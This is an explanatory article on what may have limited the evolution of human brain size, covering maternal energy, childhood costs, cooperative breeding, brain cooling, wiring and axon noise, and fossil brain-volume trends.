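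He first noticed that brain mass increases with body mass in much the same way as basal metabolic rate does under Kleiber's law. A mammal with 16 times the body mass of another has about eight times the metabolic rate and eight times the brain mass. That could be a coincidence, but a stronger clue is that pregnancy length accounted for 84% of the variation in newborn brain mass across 92 species, compared with 72% of the variation in newborn body mass.

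In a sample of 320 mammal species, those with higher metabolic rates or longer pregnancies tended to have larger adult brains for their body size. The correlations were modest, at 0.21 for metabolic rate and 0.31 for pregnancy length. Species with higher metabolic rates tended to have shorter pregnancies, so a mother seems to provide the energy for a large brain either quickly or over a long time.

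In *Maternal investment, life histories, and the costs of brain growth in mammals*, Barton and Capellini (2011) analysed brain growth before and after birth separately in up to 128 species. Longer pregnancies were linked to larger brains at birth but not to more growth afterwards. Longer breastfeeding was linked only to more growth after birth. When they excluded humans, whose brains grow exceptionally after birth, metabolic rate was linked only to growth before birth. These results fit the idea that the mother's energy supply matters at each stage, although comparisons between species cannot show which trait changed first.

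Not all the evidence fits Martin's original version. In bats, brain size is related to the length of pregnancy but not to metabolic rate. Differences in brain size among birds are hard to explain by development before hatching alone. Precocial chicks hatch with well-developed brains and find their own food, yet they grow up to have smaller brains for their body size than altricial birds, whose parents feed them in the nest. Van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, therefore widened the hypothesis to include energy from fathers and other helpers, and food provided long after birth.

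### Does being born early help babies learn?

Portmann thought early birth was an advantage in itself, because the baby's brain could develop among sights, sounds and people instead of in the womb. Experience easily shapes young brains, so a few extra months of it might produce a more capable adult. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* points out that newborns can already combine information from several senses, even though they can hardly move. Cusack and colleagues compare this period to the pretraining of an artificial neural network, when the network takes in a lot of data before it learns any particular task.

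Burkart and colleagues looked at babies born even earlier. In a study of 1.2 million Danish children, those born preterm had lower school grades at 15 or 16, after the researchers allowed for illness and family background. Among 227,403 men tested at 18, IQ scores were lower the more premature the birth. Preterm babies also do best when hospitals protect them from light and noise.

These findings show that getting more experience earlier is not always better. They are not evidence that human pregnancy would ideally be longer, because preterm babies miss weeks in the womb that their brains and bodies normally need. Undetected injuries and illnesses could also explain part of the difference.

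A better test would compare healthy babies born at, say, 38 and 41 weeks when they are the same age since conception. The babies born at 38 weeks would have had three more weeks of experience outside the womb. If they were better at recognising faces or speech, and stayed ahead, the extra experience would have helped. Researchers would need to allow for whatever caused the earlier births. They could also use brain scans to compare preterm infants with fetuses of the same age, as *Developmental trajectory of the prefrontal operculum and the consequences of premature birth* does.

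There is little evidence that early birth evolved to improve learning. Children keep learning for many years after birth, so two extra months outside the womb would add little unless those months were especially important. Babies may make good use of an early birth that evolved for other reasons.

### A way round the limit at birth

An adult human's brain is about 925 cubic centimetres larger than an adult chimpanzee's. Only about 215 cubic centimetres of that difference is present at birth, and the remaining 710, or 77%, develops later. Adding another 100 cubic centimetres to the adult brain without enlarging the newborn's head would require about 10% more growth after birth.

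Barton and Capellini found no sign that mammals with more brain growth before birth had less after it. Growth in each stage added to adult brain size, so selection could probably have increased growth after birth without changing growth before it.

Marsupials are an extreme example of how a mammal born with a small brain can still grow a much larger one. They are born after very short pregnancies and do most of their growing on milk, often in a pouch. Their basal metabolic rates are also about a third lower than those of placental mammals of the same mass. Yet Martin and Isler report that marsupial brains are on average about as large for their body size as placental brains, although the larger marsupials tend to fall below the placental average.

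Brain growth after birth greatly weakens the claim that birth capped adult human brain size, whether the pelvis or the mother's energy limited the baby's size. But someone had to feed and carry the child while its brain went on growing. Burkart and colleagues argue that mothers could not have raised such helpless babies alone, so help from others must have come first.

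## What does a long childhood cost, and could that cost limit the brain?

A child's brain nearly reaches its adult size by the age of five or six, but the child needs another decade or so to become an adult. During those years, other people have to feed the child, who cannot yet have children. If a larger brain means that children need more food each day or take longer to grow up, families have to find more food for each child. A longer childhood also increases the time between generations.

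### The hungriest age

In *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (2014), Kuzawa and colleagues estimated how much glucose the brain uses from birth to adulthood. They used existing positron emission tomography (PET) scans, which track a mildly radioactive form of sugar, to measure how fast brain tissue takes up glucose, and existing MRI scans to measure how much tissue there was. They multiplied the two to get the brain's total glucose use, then compared it with the energy a child uses at rest and over a whole day.

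| Brain's share of the body's energy | At birth | At the childhood peak |
|---|---|---|
| Resting energy, boys | 52.5% | 66.3% |
| Resting energy, girls | 59.8% | 65.0% |
| Daily energy, boys | 35.4% | 43.3% |
| Daily energy, girls | 38.7% | 43.8% |

The brain is largest relative to the body at birth, but its share of the body's resting energy peaks at about age five, at roughly two thirds, compared with about 20% in adults. Simon reports in *Inside the very hungry brains of preschoolers* that Kuzawa attributes the peak to synapses, the junctions between neurons. Young children have many more synapses than adults, which helps them learn quickly. The brain later removes many of them, and its energy use falls.

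Children's weight gain slows as the brain's share of the body's energy rises, is slowest at about the age when that share peaks, and speeds up again until puberty as the share falls. Kuzawa and colleagues take this as evidence that children grow slowly because their brains use so much energy.

Growing slowly saves a child energy mainly by keeping the body small, because building new tissue takes little energy each day. A five-year-old gains about 2 kilograms a year, and even if each gram took 5 kilocalories to build, that would come to only 27 kilocalories a day. By Kleiber's law, a 25-kilogram body uses about 170 kilocalories a day more at rest than an 18-kilogram one, so a child who delays that growth saves that energy every day until it happens.

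### Testing the trade-off

Children usually become leaner after infancy, then start to put on fat again between the ages of three and eight. If the brain's energy use causes the lean period, children should be leanest at about the age when the brain uses the most energy. *Why do humans undergo an adiposity rebound?* (Aronoff, Ragin and colleagues, 2022) tested this by using MRI to measure blood flow through the main arteries to the brain. Blood flow is a reasonable stand-in for glucose use, and measuring it this way does not expose children to radiation.

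In 42 children aged up to 12, blood flow to the brain peaked at 5.6 years, and body mass index (weight adjusted for height) was lowest at 4.9 years. The researchers had expected body mass index to be lowest slightly before blood flow peaked, because muscle and bone keep growing while fat is still falling. They also converted the blood flow into glucose use and got a peak of 143 grams a day, close to Kuzawa's 146 for girls but below the 167 for boys.

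Matching ages are fairly weak evidence of a trade-off, since a lot changes in a child at around five. If the trade-off happens within each child, those with unusually high blood flow for their age should also be leaner than others. Aronoff and colleagues found no sign of that, though their sample may have been too small to show it. They also measured each child only once, and they sedated or anaesthetised the children aged five and under. Sedation and anaesthesia can alter blood flow, and the estimated peak is close to the age at which they stopped using them.

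### How high is the peak?

PET scans measure the uptake of a radioactive tracer, which cells handle slightly differently from glucose, so researchers use a constant to convert tracer uptake into glucose use. If the constant is too low, glucose use looks too high. Benveniste, Dienel and colleagues (2018), in *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations Do Not Support*, point out that the best-known scans of children, by Kuzawa's co-author Harry Chugani, used a constant well below the values now accepted.

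They suspected an error because young children's brains seemed to use about a third more glucose than their oxygen use could account for. If all the extra glucose had become new tissue, the brain would have doubled in size within a month. If cells had broken it down without oxygen, lactate should have built up, but scans of 65 children showed less lactate than in adult brains. With modern values for the constant, the gap between glucose use and oxygen use shrank or disappeared.

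Other measurements also suggest a lower peak. *Glucose metabolism impairment as a hallmark of progressive myoclonus epilepsies* reports that the brain uses twice as much glucose at three to four years as in adulthood, but only 25% more oxygen at six. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* (Judaš, Sedmak and Kostović, 2013) cites older estimates that the brain uses 87% of the body's resting energy in newborns and 44% at five, with no later peak in that share.

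The brain's total energy use probably peaks in childhood. *Using the Gibbs Function as a Measure of Human Brain Development Trends* reports that studies of glucose, oxygen and blood flow all find this peak, but its height is less certain. If a five-year-old's brain uses 25% more energy than an adult's, it uses about 425 kilocalories a day. That is around half of the child's resting energy instead of two thirds, but still far above the adult share.

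### When mothers cannot replace themselves

A long childhood also has a demographic drawback. Primates with larger brains tend to breed later and less often. They also live longer, but Burkart and colleagues explain that the extra years only partly make up for the slower breeding.

The table uses invented numbers to show how this could make a population shrink. In all three populations, 4% of the young die each year until they are old enough to breed, and a female who reaches that age bears young for 24 years.

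| | Smaller brain, no help | Larger brain, no help | Larger brain, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at first birth (years) | 14 | 18 | 18 |
| Time between births (years) | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Births per mother | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Young that survive to breed | 56% | 48% | 48% |
| Surviving offspring per mother | 2.3 | 1.4 | 2.9 |

To keep a population steady, each mother must leave two offspring that survive to breed, one to replace herself and one to replace a male. In the first population, she leaves slightly more than two. The larger-brained mother without help has fewer births, and her young must survive four more years before they can breed. Her population shrinks by 28% a generation and loses about four fifths of its members in five generations.

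A larger brain could prevent this if it kept enough of the young alive. In the example, the yearly death rate would have to fall from 4% to about 2.2%. Isler and van Schaik found that survival does not improve enough in larger-brained mammals. A population's maximum growth rate falls as brain size rises, so at some size, which they call the gray ceiling, the population can no longer recover from a drought or an epidemic.

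One tentative estimate of the ceiling on brain size is 600 to 700 cubic centimetres for an ape whose mothers raise their young alone. Burkart and colleagues give about 665. Average brain volume in female great apes ranges from 326 cubic centimetres in bonobos to 434 in gorillas, while women average 1,213. These estimates are extrapolations, because no living ape has a brain near the estimated ceiling. The ceiling depends on how fast a lineage breeds and how many of its young die, so it does not apply to larger-brained animals such as elephants.

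If the estimate is right, hominins crossed the ceiling somewhere between *Homo habilis*, whose brains averaged 609 cubic centimetres, and *Homo erectus*, whose brains averaged 949. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* notes that every known *H. naledi* brain is smaller than 700, so mothers of that species could have managed without help, though they may still have had it.

### How help raises the ceiling

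Allomaternal care is help with feeding and raising young by anyone other than the mother, such as a father, grandmother or older child. When others carry and feed a child, its mother can wean it sooner and become pregnant again while it still depends on adults. Among nomadic foragers, births are about 3.3 years apart. In the table's third population, halving the time between births doubles the number of surviving offspring, although the young grow up just as slowly. Help can also keep more children alive. Natural History's *Meet the Alloparents* reports that in traditional societies with high child mortality, children were more likely to survive if people besides their parents fed them.

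Burkart and colleagues argue that better food could not have done this alone. A woman might catch enough meat for herself, but hardly enough for both herself and a helpless baby she had to carry. Somebody else had to mind the baby or share the food. Isler and van Schaik suggest that sharing began with hunting or scavenging in groups, since a few males could not eat a large carcass in one sitting. Mothers and their young would then have received some of the meat.

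Isler and van Schaik (2012), in *Allomaternal care, life history and brain size evolution in mammals*, compared 445 mammal species. Species whose mothers had more help raising young tended to have larger brains, especially among carnivores. In primates, however, more help was associated with more offspring rather than larger brains, as in marmosets and tamarins, which often have twins.

The main objection in *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis* is that marmosets and tamarins, the only primates besides humans that rely heavily on helpers, have relatively small brains. The paper adds that the 2012 comparison counted fathers as helpers, so the result could have come from two parents sharing the work.

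In *Allomaternal care, brains and fertility in mammals*, Heldstab, Isler and colleagues (2019) analysed help from fathers and from other helpers separately in 478 species. Species in which fathers helped tended to have larger brains. Help from others was associated with higher fertility, but only where fathers helped too. The researchers think fathers' help is linked to brain size because it is more reliable. When prey is scarce, other members of a wolf pack do less for the pups, while the father's help stays mostly constant. A mother can have a smaller litter in a bad year, but she can't safely underfeed a brain that is already growing. The link between fathers' care and brain size was fairly weak, though. If there were no real link, one at least this strong would appear by chance about 3% of the time.

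Marmoset fathers are reliable helpers, so unreliable help does not explain why marmosets have small brains. Isler and van Schaik point out that helpers in nonhuman primates mostly carry infants and provide little food. Much of those infants' brain growth also happens in the womb, where helpers cannot feed them. Human helpers bring food, and most human brain growth happens after birth. The explanation is sensible, but it makes humans the only primate in which help led to a larger brain, and researchers cannot test a pattern on one species.

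Living foragers are also an imperfect guide to how the help began. The anthropologist Karen Kramer warns in Harvard University's *A shift in motherhood* (2015) that these foragers already have the short birth intervals and long childhoods that researchers are trying to explain. A mother whose children became independent before the next was born would have needed much less help.

### Is childhood a cost or a benefit?

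A long childhood may also help make a large brain useful. Kuzawa suggests that as human learning came to use more energy, it slowed the body's growth and delayed maturity, which gave children longer to learn. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* describes an influential account by Kaplan and colleagues in which childhood is an investment. Children spend years learning while others feed them, then use their skills over a long adult life. The investment is worthwhile only if enough children live to use what they have learned, and adult hunter-gatherers do die at lower rates than adult chimpanzees.

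Others think childhood evolved for different reasons. Judaš and colleagues favour the anthropologist Barry Bogin's view that childhood spread because early weaning let mothers have more children, and that the extra time for learning was a secondary benefit. In *Mammalian brain development and our grandmothering life history*, Hawkes and Finlay (2018) argue that large brains result from slow maturation. On their account, if something else slowed human development, a larger brain would have followed.

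A larger brain may not take longer to grow. Leigh (2012) compared brain growth in humans and other primates and found that human brains grow faster, but found little evidence that they grow for longer. If so, another 100 cubic centimetres of brain might not lengthen childhood, though children would still need more food. In a five-year-old, the extra tissue would use about 29 kilocalories a day if children's brain tissue uses 25% more energy than adults', or 46 if it uses twice as much.

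If a larger brain does delay adulthood, it can considerably reduce the number of surviving offspring a mother leaves. Suppose mothers in the table's third population had their first child a year later but stopped having children at the same age as before. Each would have slightly fewer births, and her young would face another year of risk before they could breed. She would leave about 8% fewer surviving offspring, so the larger brain would have to raise survival or fertility by about 9% to make up for this. The extra year might allow that if she used it to become a much better forager, but not if she only waited for her body to grow.

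The gray ceiling is a poor explanation for why human brains stopped getting larger. With help raising children, human populations can grow faster than chimpanzee populations despite humans' larger brains, so mothers whose children had somewhat larger brains could probably still have replaced themselves. Selection could still have stopped brain growth well below the higher ceiling that this help allows, if a longer or hungrier childhood reduced survival and reproduction more than the extra ability improved them.

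## Could heat, wiring or slow nerve signals limit brain size?

Brains also face physical limits that more food can't remove. Brain tissue gives off heat, its wiring takes up space, and its signals take time to arrive. All three problems could be worse in a larger brain, and some researchers have suggested that they limited the size of the human brain.

### How the brain loses heat

Nearly all the energy a brain uses ends up as heat, which blood carries away as it flows through every part of the brain. Without blood flow, a large brain would be more likely to overheat, because a solid object loses heat through its surface, and doubling its volume increases its surface by only 59%. The physiologist George Brengelmann calculated the cooling effect of blood flow in one of the commentaries that accompany *Brain evolution in Homo* (Falk, 1990).

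A brain running on 20 watts gives off 1,200 joules of heat a minute. About 750 millilitres of blood flow through it in that time, so each millilitre takes up about 1.6 joules. Warming a millilitre of blood by 1 °C takes about 4 joules, so the blood leaves the brain about 0.4 °C warmer than it arrived, or closer to 0.3 °C if the brain runs on 16 or 17 watts.

If the brain and its blood flow both doubled, 1,500 millilitres of blood a minute would carry away 40 watts of heat and would still warm by 0.4 °C. Blood flow has to increase with heat production anyway, because the same blood brings the oxygen that the brain burns. Brengelmann points out that a litre of arterial blood carries about 200 millilitres of oxygen, and that burning all of it would warm the litre by only about 1 °C. A brain of any size would therefore run out of oxygen before it could warm its blood by more than that.

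In real mammals, blood flow increases slightly less than brain volume, but energy use increases even less, so a larger brain should be no warmer. *Thermodynamic constraints on neural dimensions, firing rates, brain temperature and size* (Karbowski, 2009) used data from six species in which doubling the brain's volume multiplied its blood flow by about 1.87. Doubling the volume multiplies the brain's energy use by only about 1.8. Karbowski's model also includes heat loss through the scalp, which cools only the outermost few millimetres of a human brain. Deep inside, the brain was 0.1 to 0.2 °C warmer than the incoming blood in every species except the mouse.

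Karbowski concluded that heat would not prevent brains from growing heavier than 5 kilograms, his figure for the largest known brain. Sperm whale brains, which weigh up to 9.2 kilograms, support his conclusion. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* (2014) draws the same conclusion from his calculations, provided that blood flow and energy use follow the usual pattern in still larger brains. A human brain 100 cubic centimetres larger would need about 56 millilitres more blood a minute, a little over 1% of what the heart pumps at rest.

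Vertebrates with warmer bodies tend to have larger brains for their body size, which is the opposite of what we would expect if heat were the main limit on brain size. Gillooly and McCoy (2014), in *Brain size varies with temperature in vertebrates*, compared 148 species and found that, for a given body size, brains were about eight times as large at a body temperature of 40 °C as at 0 °C, perhaps because a warmer body supplies energy faster. The trend did not appear among mammals alone, whose body temperatures vary little, so it is weak evidence about humans.

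### When the blood itself is hot

Blood cools the brain only if it arrives cooler than the brain, and during hard exercise the muscles heat all the blood in the body. Brengelmann notes that a runner who drinks enough can sweat nearly 2 litres an hour. Evaporating that much sweat removes about 1,400 watts, 70 times the heat a brain produces. In dry air, sweating keeps arterial blood below 39 °C even during a marathon. In humid air, or under heavy clothing, sweat evaporates too slowly, and both blood and brain heat up. Brain function begins to suffer at about 4 or 5 °C above normal.

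Staying cool is therefore much harder during exertion in the heat than when sitting in the shade, but this is mostly a problem for the body as a whole. Another 100 cubic centimetres of brain would add a little over 1 watt to the hundreds of watts of heat that a runner has to lose. Brengelmann also expects the liver and kidneys to overheat before the brain, because the body reduces their blood supply during severe exercise but maintains the brain's.

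### The radiator hypothesis

Hominins that foraged on the African savanna at midday would have faced this problem. Peter Wheeler, who later proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis with Aiello, argued that walking upright helped them stay cool. An upright hominin exposes about 40% as much of its body to the overhead sun as one on all fours. Standing also raises the body into cooler, faster-moving air. Once less skin faced the sun, hominins could lose most of their body hair and cool themselves by sweating. Wheeler thought this removed an obstacle to larger brains, though something else had to make them useful.

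The anthropologist Dean Falk proposed that the head has its own cooling system, an idea that came partly from a car mechanic's remark that an engine can only be as big as its radiator can cool. Blood drains from the head mainly through the jugular veins in the neck when people lie down, but more of it drains through a network of veins around the spine when they stand. Falk argued that early hominins adapted to this change in two ways. *Australopithecus afarensis* and the robust australopithecines, a side branch with huge back teeth, evolved one enlarged channel at the back of the skull. The lineage from *Australopithecus africanus* to *Homo* evolved many small emissary veins, which pass through holes in the skull.

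The physiologists Michel Cabanac and Heiner Brinnel had found that blood in these veins can change direction. In cold people it flowed slowly outwards or not at all, but in people overheated by exercise it flowed rapidly inwards from the scalp, where sweat had cooled it. Falk proposed that the veins first evolved to drain blood and later served as a radiator, which allowed the brain to grow in *Homo* but not in the robust australopithecines.

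Brengelmann doubted that the veins could carry enough cool blood to matter. The largest are only 1 or 2 millimetres wide, and they empty into broad channels on the brain's surface. Blood exchanges heat with tissue mainly in vessels less than a tenth of a millimetre wide, so the cooled blood would have to return to the heart before it could cool brain tissue. Falk replied that the visible veins belong to a much larger network of microscopic ones. Brinnel also reported that cooling the head lowered eardrum temperature only in overheated people, as the hypothesis predicts, but researchers disagree about whether eardrum temperature reflects brain temperature.

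The fossil evidence is weaker. Veins do not fossilise, so Falk counted the holes they leave in the skull. The table shows how often skulls have one of these, the mastoid hole behind the ear. Its figures come from commentaries by William Kimbel and Andrew Whiten.

| Group | Skulls with a mastoid hole |
|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 16% |
| Gorillas | 30% |
| Orangutans | 79% (11 of 14) |
| *Australopithecus africanus* | 40% (2 of 5) |
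| *Australopithecus robustus*, a robust species | 50% (2 of 4) |

If Falk is right, the holes should be more common in *A. africanus* than in robust species, but the samples are too small to show a difference either way. Orangutans have the holes about as often as humans do but don't have large brains, and 40% of *Homo erectus* skulls had neither the mastoid hole nor the other hole Falk counted.

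The order of events is also uncertain. Several commentators suggested that the veins could have multiplied as the brain grew, instead of making its growth possible. Falk accepted that the two could have evolved together, and stopped calling the radiator a "prime mover" of brain growth. She called it a "prime releaser" instead, meaning that it removed a limit on that growth. But if ordinary blood flow can cool a much larger brain, heat would have done little to limit brain growth in the first place.

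Recent measurements suggest that living brains get warmer than these calculations imply. *A daily temperature rhythm in the human brain predicts survival* reports scans of 40 healthy adults in the morning, afternoon and late evening. Their brain temperatures averaged 38.5 °C and ranged from 36.1 to 40.9 °C. In 114 patients with brain injuries, direct measurements showed that the brain was on average 1 °C warmer than the rest of the body. Rzechorzek and O’Neill (2023) write in *Healthy human brains have a daily heatwave* that parts of the healthy brain reach about 40 °C every day.

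The scans infer temperature from the magnetic signals of molecules in the tissue, and injured brains may not be typical. If the figures are right, the warmest parts of a healthy brain are about 1 °C below the 42 °C at which Karbowski expects damage to begin. That would leave a smaller safety margin in hot weather than his model suggests. But to show that heat limits brain size, researchers would have to find that larger brains are hotter than smaller ones under the same conditions.

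### More brain, more wiring

A neuron sends signals along an axon, a fibre that can reach nearby cells or the other side of the brain. Grey matter contains the cell bodies and their short connections, and white matter consists mostly of long axons. A larger brain is harder to connect because doubling the number of neurons creates about four times as many possible connections.

White matter grows faster than grey matter as brains get larger, even though no large brain connects every pair of neurons. Karbowski uses a formula by Zhang and Sejnowski in which a mammal with *G* cubic centimetres of grey matter in its cortex has about 0.166 × *G*^1.23 cubic centimetres of white matter. The table applies this formula to a mouse, a human and two imaginary larger brains.

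| | Grey matter (cm³) | White matter (cm³) | White matter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.11 | 0.01 | 9% |
| Human | 680 | 506 | 43% |
| Twice the human grey matter | 1,360 | 1,187 | 47% |
| Four times the human grey matter | 2,720 | 2,784 | 51% |

A human brain would have to become 2.15 times as large to double its grey matter. Each addition of grey matter requires a little more wiring than the last, but the formula sets no maximum brain size. In a brain 13% larger than today's, like those of Ice Age *Homo sapiens*, the share of white matter would be less than one percentage point higher.

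Even with this much wiring, a larger brain is less well connected. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011) explains that a cow has about 100 times as many neurons as a mouse, but its neurons cannot grow enough to connect to the same proportion of the others. Large brains instead group neurons with similar tasks into modules, with many connections inside each module and few between them. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi therefore thinks the many specialised areas of large brains are partly a way to save wiring, and not necessarily a sign of intelligence.

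Saving too much wiring may impair thinking. In a study of 29 healthy people by Edward Bullmore and colleagues, those with the most direct communication between brain areas had the best working memory, the ability to hold several numbers in mind at once. The sample was small and the study found only a correlation, so the direct connections may not have caused the better memory.

### How long a signal takes

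An axon without a myelin sheath that is 1 micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) thick carries a signal at about 2.3 metres a second. At that speed, a signal needs about 65 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres, roughly the length of a human brain. In a brain of the same shape with twice the volume, the distance would be 26% longer and the journey would take 82 milliseconds. A task that required ten such journeys in a row would take about a sixth of a second longer.

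Thicker axons carry signals faster, but the speed of an axon without myelin rises only with the square root of its width. For a signal to cross the larger brain in the original 65 milliseconds, the axon would have to be 59% thicker. Since it would also be longer, it would take up about 3.2 times as much space. According to Scientific American, doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use, so this longer, thicker axon would use about twice as much energy.

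Long axons usually have myelin, so most real delays are shorter than in this example. Larger brains still face the same compromise between speed, space and energy. Their axons are thicker on average, but not enough to make up for the longer distances. Signals take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's.

Elephants survive with these delays, so slow signals do not make a brain larger than ours impossible, though they may make it less useful for its size. A small increase would have little effect, since making a human brain 10% larger would add only about 2 milliseconds to the 65-millisecond journey.

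### Why neurons can't keep shrinking

Smaller neurons with thinner axons would let more neurons fit into the same space and give signals less far to travel, but thin axons are unreliable. An axon carries a signal by opening ion channels in its membrane, and the random jostling of molecules can also open a channel. One such opening can set off a false signal in a very thin axon, though it makes no difference in a thick one, which has many more channels.

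The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that axons become "impossibly noisy" at a width of about 0.15 to 0.2 micrometres. Laughlin estimates that the thinnest axons in the brain already send about six false signals a second, and that slightly thinner ones would send more than 100. Stiffer ion channels would open by accident less often, but the neuron would need more energy to open them.

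Karbowski estimates that noise limits axons to a minimum width of 0.1 micrometres, the width of the thinnest known axons. He calculates that heat would become dangerous only below 0.026 micrometres, so noise becomes a problem well before heat does. The average axon in the mouse cortex is about 0.3 micrometres thick, and Karbowski expects the human average to be similar. Axons could be somewhat thinner, but halving their width would slow signals by about 30%.

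Noise limits how densely neurons can be packed in a brain of any size. If selection favours more neurons and they cannot shrink much further, the brain has to grow, so it needs more wiring and its signals have to travel farther.

### Is the human brain close to its best design?

Laughlin concludes that axons in the cortex are "pretty close to the physical limit". For intelligence, he expects diminishing returns rather than a hard limit comparable to the speed of light: "It becomes less and less worthwhile the more you invest in it." Vijay Balasubramanian, a physicist who studies how neurons encode information, also thinks diminishing returns are likely. Neither gives a brain size at which the returns would run out.

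The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth gives a different reason to think there is little room for improvement. Honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals have very different-looking brains, but Roth finds the same basic arrangement in their circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory. If separate lineages evolved the same arrangement, it may be the best available. But all these brains are made of neurons, so at most the similarity suggests a good way to arrange neurons.

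Changes to neurons have already made larger brains more practical. In rodents, neurons get bigger as the brain does, so doubling the brain's mass adds only 60% more neurons. In primates, most neurons stay small, so doubling the mass about doubles the number of neurons. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* reports that a rodent would need a 45-kilogram brain to have as many neurons as a human has in 1.4 kilograms. A limit calculated from rodents alone would have greatly underestimated how many neurons a mammal could have.

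Evolution could perhaps find another such improvement, but only by modifying existing cells. The neurobiologist Heinrich Reichert compares this to building a battleship from modified airplane parts. The limits on axons are therefore fairly firm for mammals, at least over the few million years in which the human brain grew.

These limits are much less informative about computation in general than about brains. Any physical computer needs space for its connections and time to send signals, and it has to cope with heat and noise, but how much these restrict it depends on its materials. In the 65 milliseconds that a thin axon needs to carry a signal across a human brain, light in a glass fibre travels about 13,000 kilometres. Wheeler compared the evolution of brain cooling to the Cray 2, a 1980s supercomputer whose designers packed its circuits tightly and cooled them in a bath of liquid fluorocarbon.

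Noise also affects electronic parts. A single stray atom can change the behaviour of a transistor about 10 nanometres (0.01 micrometres) across. Engineers can respond by changing the material or starting again with a new design, which evolution cannot do. Laughlin's minimum width of 0.15 to 0.2 micrometres applies to fibres that signal through protein channels, not to metal wires.

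## What do fossils and growth models say about when and why brain growth slowed?

If a limit or growing drawbacks stopped human brains from getting larger, skulls of different ages should show roughly when. In a 2025 study in *Brain and Cognition*, Jeffrey Stibel compared about 800 adult *Homo* skulls, grouped into 100,000-year periods. Brain growth slowed after about 300,000 years ago, as Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports in *Evolution may have capped human brain size to balance energy costs*. Average brain mass peaked roughly 100,000 years ago, with little sign of growth since.

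Most of these skulls provide little evidence about the slowdown, because 690 belong to modern humans and only 99 to other species. If the 99 were spread evenly over the 1.9 million years since *Homo erectus* appeared, each period would have about five. One or two unusually large skulls could then shift a period's average, and perhaps the estimated date of the slowdown.

Skulls of *H. sapiens* alone also show no increase in brain size after the species appeared around 300,000 years ago. *Human brains have shrunk* (DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues, 2023) covers 136 of these skulls, dated to between 300,000 and 11,700 years ago. Brain volume averaged 1,458 cubic centimetres, with no trend in either direction.

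Gingerich's analysis of 233 hominin skulls from 14 earlier studies seems to conflict with this. He found that the second period of growth lasted from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago. But he tested whether brain size moved in one direction over a whole period, and a period in which it rose and then levelled off might still pass. The result also depends on how he grouped the skulls. Grouped into 100,000-year intervals, they show two periods of growth and two standstills. Ungrouped, the whole three-million-year series changes less than random drift would predict.

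### Neanderthals

Neanderthal brains seem to have kept growing for longer. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles give an average of 1,241 cubic centimetres for early Neanderthals from Sima de los Huesos in Spain, who lived about 400,000 years ago. DeSilva and colleagues give 1,459 for 14 Neanderthals from the last 115,000 years, almost the same as their figure for *H. sapiens*. Tattersall gives 1,567 for ten late Neanderthals, compared with 1,499 for late Ice Age *H. sapiens*. So whether Neanderthals had larger brains than *H. sapiens* of the time depends on which skulls researchers include.

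Even the lower figure is well above today's average of 1,330. The largest of the ten late Neanderthals had a volume of 1,740, and the largest *H. sapiens* in Tattersall's late Ice Age sample had 1,775. Any hard limit was far above the size of an average brain today. Neanderthal birth canals were much like ours, so a roomier canal does not explain their large brains.

But they had heavier bodies, and a larger body might support a larger brain. *The Evolution of Brain and Body Size in Genus Homo* fits a line relating brain volume to body mass across seven species. The table shows the brain volume this line predicts from each species' average body mass.

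| Species | Actual volume (cm³) | Predicted volume (cm³) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo habilis* | 609 | 570 | +6% |
| *Homo erectus* | 949 | 1,100 | -14% |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 1,282 | 1,080 | +19% |
| *Homo neanderthalensis* | 1,410 | 1,720 | -18% |
| *Homo sapiens* (fossil) | 1,469 | 1,190 | +23% |
| *Homo naledi* | 545 | 690 | -21% |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 417 | 440 | -5% |

The paper concludes that humans have larger brains and bodies than earlier hominins, but that their brains are not exceptionally large for their bodies. If so, brain growth may have slowed partly because body growth slowed.

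The table supports this only loosely. Neanderthals are well below the line and *H. sapiens* well above it, even though their brain volumes were similar. Body masses are also hard to estimate from fossils. The Neanderthal average of 88 kilograms comes from six estimates, and the figure for *H. heidelbergensis* comes from one. If Neanderthals averaged 75 kilograms, the same formula would predict a brain volume of 1,420 cubic centimetres, almost exactly what they had.

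### Hominins that stayed small-brained

*H. naledi* and *H. floresiensis* lived when other hominins had brains two or three times as large, so they can't show where a hard limit on brain size lies. They do show that hominin brains could stay small, or become small again, without a hard limit causing it. For example, large mammals often evolve smaller bodies on small islands. If this happened to the ancestors of *H. floresiensis*, their brains probably shrank too.

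These two species also make the growth of hominin brains look less inevitable. Gingerich treats them as outliers, separate from the broad lineage that led to living people. Brain size rises fairly consistently in that lineage partly because researchers chose it by working backward from living people, who have large brains.

### Did a warmer climate hold brains back?

Stibel attributes the slowdown to the energy that large brains use and the heat they give off. In his 2025 study, brains were larger in cold glacial periods than in the warmer periods between them, but the difference was significant only in the last 100,000 years. He suggests that large brains were harder to keep cool in a warm climate, and that people then relied more on tools, language and shared knowledge, which he calls cognitive offloading, and had less need for larger brains. In *Climate Change Influences Brain Size in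 Humans* (2023), he had also found smaller brains in warmer periods, with a decrease beginning roughly 15,000 years ago.

Climate may have affected brain size only through body size. People in cold places tend to be heavier, and heavier people tend to have larger brains. In *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo*, Will, Krapp and colleagues (2021) found that temperature was a major predictor of body size over the last million years, but that environmental conditions explained little of the variation in brain size. Heat is also a doubtful cause of the slowdown in brain growth, because another 100 cubic centimetres of brain would add only about 1 watt to the body's heat output.

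Cold may have been a greater problem than heat. *Thermal constraints on Middle Pleistocene hominin brain evolution and cognition* reports that skull volumes rose markedly after 400,000 years ago, around the time hearths became widespread at high latitudes. It suggests that fire partly freed hominins from a thermal limit on brain size, by keeping them warm as well as by cooking their food. If warmth mattered more than cooking, this explanation is nearly the opposite of Stibel's. Both explanations rely on changes that happened at about the same time, when much else was changing too.

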